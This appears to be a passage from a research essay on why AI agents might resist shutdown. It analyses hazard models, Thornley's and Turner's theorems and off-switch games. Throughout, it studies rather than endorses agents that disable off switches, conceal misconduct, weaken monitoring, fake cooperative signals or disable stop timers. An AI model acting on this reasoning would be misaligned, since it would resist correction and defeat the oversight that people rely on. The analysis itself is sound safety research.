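Under a constant hazard, if removing the hazard is ever worth what the agent must give up, it is worth doing at the first opportunity. This makes the behavior easier to catch in a short trial, as with the end-of-horizon incentive.

That advantage can disappear if removing the hazard gets easier over time. Suppose the agent must give up 40 units of reward to remove it now, but only 10 in ten steps, because it is learning or gaining access to more tools. Removing the hazard now leaves the agent with 60, while waiting ten steps gives it 82.8, allowing for the chance that the run ends first. Saklakov acknowledges in a footnote that the choice he models, between confronting now and never confronting, would become more complex if the agent's capabilities grew. Good early behavior is therefore weak evidence about what a system that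 is still improving will do later.

### Three ways to lower a hazard

An agent can reduce its chance of being stopped in three ways. It can block the stop, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can hide the behavior that would lead the overseer to use the switch. Or it can behave so well that the overseer has no reason to use it.

*Human Control* (2023) models an agent that can intervene at two points. The agent first makes a decision that may influence the human, who then decides whether to call for a shutdown. If the human does, the agent decides whether to obey. The agent can influence the human at the first point by hiding or by behaving well, and it can disobey at the second. The model counts the system as shut down only if any subagents it has created are also off, so an agent that switches itself off after starting a copy elsewhere has not complied.

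To see how hiding and good conduct compare, let m be the probability that the agent misbehaves at a given step, and d the probability that the overseer notices misconduct and ends the run. The hazard is then

h = m × d

With m = 0.1 and d = 0.1, the hazard is 1%, as before. The agent can halve it by misbehaving half as often or by making its misconduct half as likely to be noticed. Either change adds 16.6 to its expected return, so an agent that cares only about reward will choose whichever gives up less reward.

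Blocking lowers a third factor, the probability that the overseer's attempt to stop the run works. Halving that probability is also worth 16.6. Flattery and misleading explanations belong with hiding, because they change the overseer's judgement without changing what the agent has done.

Progress with one method also changes the value of the others. A small reduction in misconduct is worth γV² × d per unit, and a small reduction in detection is worth γV² × m. The agent therefore gains little by behaving well if the overseer rarely notices misconduct, and little by hiding if it rarely misbehaves. Training that makes good conduct easier can thus weaken the incentive to conceal, while an agent that has already learned to conceal has less reason to behave better.

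So far we have assumed that misconduct brings the agent no reward of its own, but it usually brings some. Suppose an opportunity to misbehave comes up on average once every ten steps, and taking it adds 5 to the agent's reward. An agent that always declines earns 1 per step with no hazard, so its value is 100. An agent that always accepts, and is caught by the overseer one time in ten, earns an average of 1.5 per step with a hazard of 0.01, so its value is 75.4 and it would do better to decline.

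Suppose the agent can now reduce the chance of detection from 10% to 1%. Accepting every opportunity then carries a hazard of only 0.001 and has a value of 136.5. The agent would give up as much as 36.5 in value to weaken the monitoring, after which it would start to misbehave. Its record until then would be perfect. In this example, concealment raises the agent's hazard from zero to 0.001 because it makes misconduct worthwhile. The threat of a stop can keep an agent honest and still give it a reason to weaken the oversight behind the threat. A designer can't tell from a low rate of stops whether the agent has given up misconduct or is waiting for a chance to hide it.

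False alarms extend the problem to agents with no misconduct to hide. If the overseer wrongly stops a well-behaved run with probability 0.005 per step, removing that risk raises the expected discounted return of an agent with γ = 0.99 by 33.1. The agent might explain its work more clearly, which the overseer would want. It might also avoid useful actions that look suspicious, or learn which signals reassure the overseer and produce them regardless of the facts. False alarms also weaken the incentive for good conduct. If the overseer stops good and bad runs equally often, the agent's conduct has no effect on its hazard.

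When an overseer judges the agent's actual conduct, as in the model of Tennenholtz and colleagues, the survival incentive can encourage the agent to behave well. How well this works depends on whether good conduct is the easiest way to avoid being stopped. Better monitoring makes bad conduct harder to hide, and putting the off switch out of the agent's reach makes a stop harder to block. With fewer false alarms, good conduct does more to lower the hazard.

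### When resistance raises the hazard

Trying to avoid a stop can cause one, because an overseer who finds that the agent has tampered with the switch has a new reason to use it. Let x be the probability that an attempt to resist ends the run at that step. For the agent with γ = 0.99 and h = 0.01, which keeps receiving reward during the attempt, resisting raises its expected return only if x is below the following limits.

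| What success brings | Highest x at which resisting pays |
|---|---|
| Safety for the current step only | 1% |
| Half the hazard from then on | 26% |
| No hazard from then on | 50% |

An agent gains so little from avoiding shutdown temporarily that even a small chance of provoking one makes the attempt not worthwhile, but avoiding shutdown permanently is worth a much larger risk. An overseer who can't prevent every attempt can therefore still deter many of them by making success temporary, for example by regularly inspecting and repairing the switch.

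Lasting suspicion deters temporary resistance even more strongly. Suppose the agent blocks one possible stop with certainty, but the overseer watches it more closely from then on. The gain of 0.5 disappears if the later hazard rises from 1% to just 1.02%. If it rises to 1.1%, the agent loses almost 2 points overall. A patient agent that foresees this reaction will not block the stop, even though it would benefit from a lower hazard.

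But the extra hazard deters the agent only if it depends on whether the agent resists. If the overseer raises the hazard to 10% whatever the agent does, the agent has less to lose and so more reason to confront. Cooperating is then worth only 9.2 to the agent, and the cost threshold in Saklakov's model rises from 48.75 to 89.8.

Saklakov also models the overseer's reaction as a game between a human who can trust or preempt and an AI system that can cooperate or fight. If the system gains by fighting, the human expects it to fight and shuts it down first, so Saklakov concludes that stable peace is possible only when the system would lose by fighting. Because both sides in this game know each other's incentives, the human doesn't need to wait for evidence of resistance and can't mistake a harmless system for a dangerous one. A real overseer would have to infer the system's incentives from its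 behavior, which gives the system a reason to look cooperative. If the system can hide its resistance, the overseer can't respond to it, and deterrence fails.

### The same choice in economics

*Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (Yaari, 1965) models how a person should plan when they don't know how long they will live. The person weights the benefit of consumption at each future age by the probability of reaching that age. They take these probabilities as given and decide only how to spend and save, so they correspond to an agent that cannot control its hazard.

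Other economists model people who can buy a longer life. In *Life-Cycle Consumption and Willingness to Pay for Increased Survival*, Shepard and Zeckhauser (1982) describe going to the doctor as buying survival and eating a chocolate eclair as possibly selling it. They used 1978 income data to estimate what American men would pay to reduce their risk of death. For a man who couldn't borrow or buy an annuity, the value of avoiding one death rose from $500,000 at age 20 to $1.25 million at 40, then fell to $630,000 at 60. A 40-year-old would therefore pay about $1,250 to lower his risk by one in a thousand. As in the formula γhV, the payment is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value at stake. That value changes with a person's age, but it is the same at every step for the agent in the formula.

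Ehrlich and Yin (2004), in *Rationalizing Diversities in Age-Specific Life Expectancies and Values of Life Saving*, make the hazard itself depend on the person's choices. They build on work by Ehrlich and Becker (1972) on self-protection, which means spending to make a loss less likely. Everyone has a natural death rate, which rises with age, and can reduce it through preventive medicine, diet, exercise and safety measures. If I is the reduction in the death rate, its cost is

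C = cIᵅ

where α is greater than 1, so each further reduction costs more than the one before. The person keeps buying protection until the cost of a little more equals the value of the life it would save. Death is not worth zero in this model, because people also care about what they leave to their heirs, and that lowers the amount they would pay to avoid it. In simulations based on American mortality data, self-protection had a noticeable effect on life expectancy.

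For an agent, each permanent cut in the hazard makes the next one more valuable, which gives it a reason to remove the hazard altogether. Ehrlich and Yin's rising costs work against this, and people settle for partial protection because nobody can buy complete safety from death. But an agent that has disabled the only switch may need no further effort to keep it disabled, in which case Saklakov's single payment for permanent safety describes its situation fairly well. If the overseer has several independent ways to stop the run and repairs each one that fails, the agent has to keep spending resources on protection, and at some point further protection isn't worth the resources it takes.

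## Which agents want a lower hazard

The robot in the previous calculations earned 1 point per step while it ran and nothing afterwards, so stopping always left it worse off. If it lost points at each step instead, it would give up reward to raise its hazard. An agent's incentive to survive therefore depends on how it values continuing compared with stopping.

### Death as missing probability

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Martin, Everitt and Hutter studied this question for AIXI, an idealised agent that can learn any environment a computer program could generate. No computer can run AIXI exactly, and they warn that agents people build may behave differently.

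At each step AIXI acts and then receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. Its model gives every possible percept a probability, and these probabilities can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, a hazard that can depend on the agent's action. If two percepts are possible, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.39, then with probability 0.01 no percept arrives, and the agent never acts again because it chooses each action in response to its latest percept.

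A more familiar model of death is a state that the agent can never leave and that gives the same reward at every step. Martin and colleagues prove that the two models are equivalent if that reward is zero. If we assign the missing 0.01 to a death state with zero reward, the probabilities add up to 1 and the value of every policy stays the same, because each new term is a probability multiplied by zero. An agent with missing probability in its model therefore behaves as though death were worth exactly zero, even if its designers never chose that value.

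Two theorems follow for an agent that knows its environment. If no reward is negative and some available action has a nonzero value, that value must be positive, so the agent never takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death. If every reward is negative, continuing is always worth less than zero, so the agent takes a certainly fatal action whenever one is available.

### Subtracting a constant from every reward

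Suppose a robot with γ = 0.9 earns 0.8 per minute for cleaning and 0.5 for idling. It faces no outside hazard, but it can switch itself off. The table gives the value of each choice under three reward schemes.

| Choice | Original rewards | 1 subtracted while running | 1 subtracted while running and while off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean forever | 8 | −2 | −2 |
| Idle forever | 5 | −5 | −5 |
| Switch off now | 0 | 0 | −10 |

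With the original rewards, the robot's best choice is to clean. Subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the values of cleaning forever and idling forever by 10 each, so cleaning still beats idling. Such a shift normally doesn't change behavior in reinforcement learning. But a robot that is off receives no rewards to subtract from, so switching off is still worth zero and becomes the best choice. In the last column, the designer treats "off" as a state with its own reward and lowers that reward too, which makes cleaning the best choice again.

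In the formula for one safe step, γhV, V is the value of continuing minus the value of stopping. The agent will give up reward to lower its hazard if continuing is worth more, and to raise it if stopping is worth more. If the two are equal, it won't give up reward to change the hazard in either direction. Truncation makes the two values nearly equal, because the learner still credits the agent with the reward it expected after the cut.

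The two theorems don't cover agents with both positive and negative rewards, but the same comparison works. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per minute and receives 30 points when it finishes a 40-minute job, with no discounting. At the start, finishing the job is worth 30 − 40 = −10, so the robot would rather be off. After ten minutes, the remaining penalties cancel the bonus. From then on, the robot has a survival incentive that grows as the job nears completion. An agent with a fixed reward function can therefore want a higher hazard early in a run and a lower one later.

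Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device. An agent that seeks termination would destroy itself once it became capable enough, and the designer wouldn't have to specify in advance what counts as too capable. They admit that such an agent would be a safety risk. By the earlier formulas, an agent that earns −1 per step, with γ = 0.99 and a hazard of 0.01, has a continuation value of −50.25 and would accept a one-time penalty of up to 49.25 to make sure that the run ends after the present step. If an overseer stops runs that look bad, the agent can end its run by misbehaving where the overseer can see it.

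### Agents that come to believe they are safe

An agent decides how much to give up for a lower hazard based on the hazard it believes it faces, which may differ from the true one. AIXI starts with many candidate models of its environment and gives more weight to those that predicted its percepts best. For every risky model, Martin and colleagues define a safe twin that predicts the same percepts in the same proportions but has no missing probability.

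Suppose the true hazard is 0.01 and the agent initially assigns equal probability to the risky model and its safe twin. Each step it survives multiplies the odds on the risky model by 0.99. The last column below shows the most points that an agent with γ = 0.99 that earns 1 point per step would give up to remove the hazard permanently, if the alternative is never to remove it.

| Steps survived | Belief in the risky model | Estimated hazard | Most it would pay |
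|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.005 | 24.9 |
| 100 | 27% | 0.003 | 13.3 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.00007 | 0.3 |

The true gain from removing the hazard is 49.75 in every row. The agent never learns this, because only its own death would favor the risky model over its twin, and it can't learn after dying. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the hazard on the path it follows tends to zero, whatever the true hazard is. The longer an agent of this kind survives, the less it is willing to give up for its survival.

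Dangers the agent has always avoided are an exception. Suppose one action is perfectly safe and another sends the agent over a cliff. If the agent always takes the safe action, its experience gives it no reason to favor the risky model or its twin, because both make the same predictions about that action. The agent can go on believing that the cliff would kill it. Similarly, an agent that has never touched a guarded off switch could keep a high estimate of the danger of touching it while its estimate of the ordinary hazard falls.

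The result applies to an agent with a single life. Most reinforcement learning algorithms learn from many runs, including ones that ended in termination, so they can estimate the hazard correctly. An agent that learns only from its current run, in which it has not yet been terminated, would be closer to AIXI's position.

### Any preference is enough

AIXI maximises reward, whereas *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves a similar two-sided result from preferences alone. In the earlier example, the agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Its choice affects only the probability of a press, not what happens if the button is pressed or if it isn't.

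The theorem needs six assumptions, which Thorstad sets out along with the result. In plain words, they are:

1. The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
2. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
3. If it prefers one prospect to another, it prefers a higher chance of getting the better one.
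4. If it is indifferent between two prospects, shifting probability from one to the other makes no difference to it.
5. It looks at least one step ahead, predicts what it would do after each outcome, and judges its present actions by those predictions.
6. It is indifferent between two histories that differ only in whether it tried to manipulate the button.

The proof first reduces six prospects to two. The agent has three actions, and the button may or may not be pressed after each. The three prospects in which the button is pressed differ only in the agent's earlier action. By assumptions 4 and 6, the agent is indifferent between them, so we can call all three P. For the same reason, we can call the other three U.

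Because the agent looks ahead, it treats each action as a gamble between P and U. The probability of U is 0.98 if the agent prevents a press, 0.9 if it leaves the button alone, and 0.1 if it causes a press. By assumption 3, the agent ranks preventing first if it prefers U and causing first if it prefers P. Thornley also assumes that an agent never takes an action when it strictly prefers another available action, so the agent makes the same choice every time.

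Since trying costs nothing here, only an agent with no preference between U and P has no reason to interfere.

Thornley's second theorem shows that a useful agent will rarely be indifferent between a short run and a long one. Suppose an agent can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short or a long run, and prefers more facts to fewer when the runs are the same length. If it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 2 in a long one, it must prefer 3 facts in a long run to 3 in a short one, because it prefers 3 facts in a long run to 2. The same reasoning shows that it can be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent in at most 6 of them. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one of the two runs, so it has a reason to affect the button. The argument assumes that, for any two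 outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Neutrality about run length drops this assumption.

The third theorem deals with agents that must sacrifice something to manipulate the button. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. Then it would also give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown and discover the 101. More patient agents would give up more, which matches the effect of γ in the numerical model. Thornley concludes that patience makes an agent both more useful and harder to shut down.

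Thornley doubts that developers could escape the theorem by training an agent to violate the sixth assumption, for two reasons. First, the agent may learn to avoid only the methods that its developers penalised. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still build a decoy or get another agent to block it. Second, the agent's dislike of manipulation might be too weak to outweigh an unusually large gain. Thorstad instead replies that a request to shut down carries information, which can change whether the agent prefers U to P.

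### How many reward functions favor staying on

Thornley's first theorem assumes a preference and does not establish how many agents prefer to continue. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; published at a conference in 2021) addresses that question by comparing reward functions. Saklakov relies on this work for his claim that agents will almost always confront.

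Their model has a finite number of states, each with its own reward, and shutdown is a state that leads only back to itself. They consider the different ways of reassigning a reward function's rewards among the states. When they write that "most" reward functions favor an action, they are comparing how many of these reassignments favor it with how many favor the alternative.

Suppose an agent can settle permanently in the shutdown state or in one of three rooms, and cares only about its long-run average reward. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. The shutdown state gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so the agent does best to avoid shutdown in the other 18. With 99 rooms and 100 different rewards, shutdown would be best in 1% of the assignments.

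Turner and colleagues also prove a result for every discount factor below 1. Suppose the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after another, once the states are relabeled, and the agent can't reach either set of states in any other way. Then at least as many reassignments of rewards among the states make the first action optimal as make the second optimal. In this sense, keeping more options open tends to be optimal.

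This result doesn't always apply to shutdown. Suppose the agent can reach the three rooms only through a corridor, where it can't stay. Shutdown keeps the agent in the same state from the next step on, and no future through the corridor does that, so none is a copy of shutdown. Suppose also that shutdown, the corridor and the three rooms all have different rewards. When γ is close to 0, only the next reward matters, so the agent prefers shutdown if its reward is higher than the corridor's, which is true in half of the possible assignments of rewards to states. As γ approaches 1, the corridor's reward stops mattering, and shutdown is best in only a quarter of the assignments.

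The claim that most reward functions favor avoiding shutdown is best supported when the agent maximises average reward, which means it hardly discounts future rewards at all. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies this version of the claim to the video game Pac-Man. Policies that maximise average reward tend to avoid dying immediately, even though most reward functions don't resemble the game's own score.

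The count of reward functions that favor staying on also depends on letting the shutdown state have any of the possible rewards. In the model of Martin and colleagues, death is always worth zero. If every other reward is positive, every reward function favors staying on, and if every other reward is negative, none does. A designer who chooses the range of rewards may thus determine whether the agent favors staying on, a question that Turner and colleagues answer by counting reward functions.

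Turner and Tadepalli (2022) note that Turner's result applies to agents that can observe the whole state of their environment and act optimally, whereas trained agents may be far from optimal. They extend the analysis to many other ways of making decisions, provided that someone can redirect the decision-maker towards different goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also cites Turner's separate argument that trained policies don't optimise reward. This makes it risky to infer a trained system's behaviour from a theorem about optimal policies.

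### Thorstad's three objections

One claim is that if an agent values continuing more than stopping, it will give something up to lower its hazard. Another is that many agents do value continuing more. Thorstad raises three objections to how Turner and colleagues use their theorems, and these affect the two claims differently.

Thorstad's first objection, which he calls premise shifting, is that a theorem about avoiding shutdown doesn't establish that AI systems will seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would also gather resources at the expense of others, but they offer little argument for it. In their model, power means the ability to achieve a range of goals, and an agent could want that ability in order to save whales. Thorstad also cites Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options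 by leaving it with fewer others to interact with. These points concern what an agent would do beyond avoiding shutdown. An agent can have an incentive to survive without wanting global control, so the objection doesn't refute either claim.

His second objection, threat durability, is that a designer could easily remove the danger if it came only from counting states. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, and where it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. In the example with three rooms, suppose Dreamland has 12 states. The agent could now settle in 15 places, 12 of them in Dreamland, so the highest reward falls there in 80% of assignments. By the reasoning that made shutdown unattractive, most agents should now choose Dreamland.

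Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If agents would go to Dreamland, designers have a simple way to make them harmless. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that the dream states are much the same and value them accordingly, then we can infer little about its choice from the number of states, and the argument that it would avoid shutdown loses its support too. The second possibility seems more likely, and it is a serious problem for the claim that most agents value continuing. It doesn't affect the conditional claim, because an agent that values its work outside Dreamland has as much reason to stay out of Dreamland as to avoid the off switch.

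Thorstad's third objection, which he calls motivational inertness, is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Suppose an agent gives shutdown a value of 3 and every other state a value of 2 or less. Most rearrangements of these values may favor staying on, but this agent will still shut down. We could learn something about real agents from the theorem only if such an agent could easily have ended up with the rearranged values. Thorstad compares this with his own attitude to an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. He doesn't think he could easily have had these values reversed, and adding blackmail and murder to his options wouldn't make him any more likely to harm her.

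This is the strongest of the three objections to the claim about how common such agents are, because the argument needs an account of how training produces values and lacks one. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), whose work Thorstad discusses in his paper on the shutdown problem, tried to supply one. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have led it to behave optimally in training. These functions can assign any reward to states that the agent never visited. Suppose one of them favors shutdown in an unfamiliar situation. Swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of another unvisited state, to which the agent can always return, gives a second reward function that is just as likely. If γ is high enough, the second one favors staying on. Each further state of this kind gives another such reward function, so the share that favors shutdown can become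 very small.

Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. He argues that a system that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake, even if it has never come across one, because it has learned what theft is. Likewise, an agent that has learned in training to honor shutdown requests may honor them in new situations. He accepts that current training may include too few shutdown requests to teach this, but the theorem doesn't support that claim, which is about training data.

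These objections do not weaken the conditional claim, because it compares continuing with stopping and does not depend on counting reward functions. An agent could be an exception only if it violated one of Thornley's assumptions, for example by disliking manipulation for its own sake, or if it were wrong about its hazard, as AIXI is after a long life. The case for a survival incentive in a particular agent does not always depend on counting either. If a designer gives only positive rewards and records every stop as termination, the training reward already makes continuing worth more than stopping. It remains unclear how closely that agent's learned behavior follows the reward.

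## Off-switch analyses: when being stopped is informative

In the models so far, the agent knows its reward function, so a stop only takes away future reward. But a person may stop an agent because they see it is about to do something harmful. If the agent is trying to do what that person wants, and isn't sure what that is, a stop can save it from a mistake, so it has a reason to leave the off switch working.

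### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study this idea with one robot, one human and one proposed action. The action has some value U to the human. She knows U but can't write it down for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over it. The robot's goal is to get the human as much value as possible. It moves first and has three options:

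1. It can act at once without consulting the human, for instance by disabling the off switch. This is worth U.
2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. It can defer, which means telling the human what it plans to do and waiting. She then either lets it act, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

A rational human lets the robot act if U is at least 0 and switches it off otherwise. Deferring to her is therefore worth U when U is positive and 0 when U is negative. This is never worse than acting, which is worth U, or switching off, which is worth 0, so deferring is at least as good on average whatever the robot believes about U. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, deferring is strictly better on average than both.

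Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 6 − 4 = 2. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the human's judgement is worth 4 to the robot. A more confident robot gains less from deferring but still gains something. If it is 99% sure that U is +10, acting is worth 9.8 and deferring is worth 9.9.

The survival incentive came from the value of continuing, which the agent loses if stopped. In this example, the robot expects the action to be worth 2 before it hears from the human. If a rational human presses the switch, the robot learns that the action is worth −10, so it has nothing to gain from resisting.

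This works only because the robot is unsure about U and because U is what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the robot is certain of U, deferring is optimal only when the human is perfectly rational, and even then it is no better than the robot's own choice. A cleaning robot that earns one point per minute is certain of its reward, and that reward is not what the operator wants. The operator may have a good reason to stop it, but that reason doesn't affect how many points it would have earned by continuing.

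### A random stop carries no information

Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the robot acts or is switched off. Deferring to the coin is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, while acting is still worth 2, so the robot gains 1 by disabling the switch. The coin stops good and bad actions equally often, so the robot learns nothing about U from being stopped.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point more generally. If the human's choice has a fixed probability that doesn't depend on U, deferring is never better than the best of the agent's other two options, acting and switching itself off. They distinguish a person pressing the switch from a random failure such as a lightning strike.

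The argument for deference therefore doesn't support a purely random stopping time. To remove the end-of-horizon incentive without creating new ones, the designer needs a stop that doesn't depend on what the agent does. But the agent can't learn from such a stop whether it was doing the right thing. If it expects its work to be valuable and can disable the timer, it has the same reason to disable it as an agent with a fixed reward. The designer needs some other way to remove that reason, such as compensating the agent for being stopped.

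The agent could still defer to a person on whether to disable the timer. If it doesn't know why the designer installed the timer, a refusal to let it disable the timer would be informative, even though the timer's own stops are not. The agent would then leave the timer on as long as it had reason to trust the designer's judgement about it.

### Stops that are partly random

Many stops are partly random and partly a matter of judgement. An overseer may sometimes press the switch by mistake, or a designer may connect a random timer to the overseer's switch.

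Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This beats acting, which is worth 2, only while e is below 0.4. At e = 0.5 the human is no better than the coin.

Alternatively, suppose the human is always right, but with probability q a timer stops the robot before she can decide. Deferring is then worth 6(1 − q), which is better than acting when q is below 2/3. The robot accepts a fairly high chance of random stopping as long as disabling the switch would also deprive it of the human's judgement.

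In both cases, whenever acting is expected to be worth more than switching off, we can split the advantage of deferring into two parts:

deferring − acting = (gain from information) − P(stop) × E[U]

The last term is what the robot would lose if stops were just as frequent but random. The gain from information is minus the covariance between a stop and U, so it is larger when stops coincide more strongly with bad actions.

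| Who or what decides | Chance of a stop | Loss if stops were random | Gain from information | Deferring minus acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rational human | 0.40 | 0.80 | 4.80 | +4.0 |
| A rational human, after a 10% chance of a random stop | 0.46 | 0.92 | 4.32 | +3.4 |
| A human who errs 20% of the time | 0.44 | 0.88 | 2.88 | +2.0 |
| A coin | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | −1.0 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a split of this kind for a robot whose belief about U is normally distributed. Their information term is the variance of that belief times the average rate at which the human's chance of approving rises with U. It is large when the robot is very uncertain about U and the human responds strongly to U.

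If the timer has a 10% chance of stopping the robot at random, it causes about 22% of all stops. A robot that can't tell what caused a stop expects the action to be worth about −7.4, so it has no reason to undo the stop. If it can tell that the timer caused it, it still expects the action to be worth 2 and would gain by undoing the stop. It would also gain 0.6 by disabling the timer in advance while leaving the human's control intact. A designer who relies on the human's judgement to protect the timer should therefore make the timer hard to separate from the human's control, and make their stops hard to tell apart.

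### How reliable the human has to be

The limit of 0.4 on the human's error rate in the example equals the robot's probability that the action is bad. This holds more generally. Suppose the possible values are +10 and −10, and the robot thinks the action is good with probability p of at least 0.5. If the human errs with probability e, deferring is worth 10(p − e) and acting is worth 10(2p − 1), so deferring is better when e is less than 1 − p, the probability that the robot would be wrong to act. A robot that is 99% sure the action is good therefore defers only to a human who errs less than 1% of the time.

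Sometimes the robot should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has fairly good information about what it is supposed to do, and the toddler couldn't judge a problem with its driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. *The Veto Variable* cites a related result by Milli and colleagues that an agent can serve an imperfectly rational human better by acting on her underlying preferences than by following her literal instructions.

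People also tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an imperfect human lets the robot act with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where e is now the base of natural logarithms and β measures how unreliable she is. At β = 0 she is perfectly rational, and as β grows her choice approaches a coin flip. With values of +10 and −10, she reaches the 40% error rate at which the robot stops deferring when β is about 25.

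Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumptions about normal distributions and this particular pattern of errors. They treat an imperfect human as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite utility function. The robot's best option then depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the human's reliability in each of those cases. The statement of their main theorem contains a misprint, but the proof gives the right formula. If a is the chance that the human stops a good action and b is the chance that she allows a bad one, deferring in the example is worth

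6 − 6a − 4b

In this game, only false alarms, where the human stops a good action, give the robot a reason to bypass her. If she never stops a good action, deferring is at least as good as acting, however many bad actions she allows. Even if she approves everything, the robot gets 2, the same as it would get by acting. If she never allows a bad action, the robot does better to bypass her once she stops more than two thirds of good ones. A random timer also causes false alarms.

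Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that a human who tries to minimize her own utility is unrealistic. This doesn't affect the arithmetic, because with only two choices any mistake means choosing the worse one. Their more serious objection is that the robot in this model never learns the human's preferences from her behavior. In their own version, the human sends the robot information about her preferences, which the robot uses to estimate her utility function. If she is less than perfectly rational, the robot stays under her supervision only if it keeps track of how uncertain its estimate is, which a system that learns a single best guess of her preferences does not do.

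The paper also identifies a source of apparent error in how developers train language models. Annotators usually have to choose the better of two answers, even when they find the two impossible to compare. If they choose at random, they may reverse their choice the next time, and the system will take them to be less rational than they are. By the argument above, this weakens its reason to defer.

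### When the agent trusts itself too much

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that even a small chance of error can make the result fail. An assistant named Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90, so booking without asking is worth 40. Asking is worth 40.5 if her answer always reflects what she wants. But if the chance of a misleading answer is above about 1.2%, Rob does better to book without asking. An error rate above 1.2% seems likely enough, since Alice might mishear the question, misjudge what she wants or lie about it.

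Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to the theorem that free information never makes a rational agent worse off on average, which Neth traces to Good (1967). Neth points out that deferring requires Rob to do what Alice decides as well as receive information from her. The theorem therefore gives Rob a reason to listen to Alice, but no reason to let her stop the booking. If her answers are misleading 2% of the time, asking and obeying is worth slightly less than 40, while asking and then choosing freely is worth exactly 40, because Rob would make the booking regardless of her answer.

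Neth also doubts that every agent would want the information. Good's theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may avoid evidence because the evidence could mislead it. Correct updating also takes so much computation that real agents can probably only approximate it, and an agent that knows this about itself may sometimes rationally refuse free information.

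If Rob's beliefs about Alice are accurate, his decision not to ask doesn't harm her on average. The danger comes from misplaced confidence. In the earlier example, suppose the correct probability that the action is good is 0.6, but a programming mistake makes the robot believe it is 0.99. With a human who errs 10% of the time, the robot calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 8.9, so it acts. In fact, acting is worth 2 and deferring 5. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs cases in which errors in the robot's model of the reward remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands. He argues that a system's obedience should depend on less, such as one small, verified module, rather than on all its beliefs about human values.

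Making the robot uncertain about human preferences was meant to avoid having to specify its reward exactly. Neth argues that the difficulty returns, because someone now has to specify the robot's initial beliefs about those preferences. He sees a dilemma in proving that AI systems will defer. A proof needs strong assumptions that may not hold for real systems, and weaker assumptions cover more systems but prove little. AI systems may still usually defer in practice, but a single failure could cause great harm if the action is irreversible.

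Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Further uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

### Repeated questions and costly answers

The off-switch game is based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a robot tries to maximise a human's utility while learning what that utility is. The game assumes that it is played once, that the robot loses nothing by asking the human, and that the human is rational. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) finds that small changes to any of these assumptions can lead the robot to stop deferring.

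In the example, asking the rational human is worth 4, so the robot does better to act if waiting for an answer reduces the payoff by more than that. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond) examines whether deference survives when there are several agents. When agents compete, one that waits for approval may lose out to one that doesn't.

Asking about the same action more than once causes a different problem, because the robot learns from each answer. Suppose the human errs 10% of the time, independently on each occasion. After one approval, the robot is 93% sure that the action is good. Acting is then worth 8.6 and asking again 8.3, so it has no reason to defer. If the human approves the action and later tries to stop it, the two signals cancel out. The robot again expects the action to be worth 2, so it would rather continue. This matters for long runs, where an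 overseer may approve of the work at first and change their mind later. If the overseer has learned something new in the meantime, the later signal should count for more, but the robot has to recognise that.

Another limitation Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention is that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If there is another source, the robot may do better to disable the switch, gather the information and decide for itself. For instance, a document that reveals U exactly is worth 6 to the robot, while deferring to a human who errs 10% of the time is worth 5. An agent therefore gains less from letting people stop it as it gets better at working out what they want.

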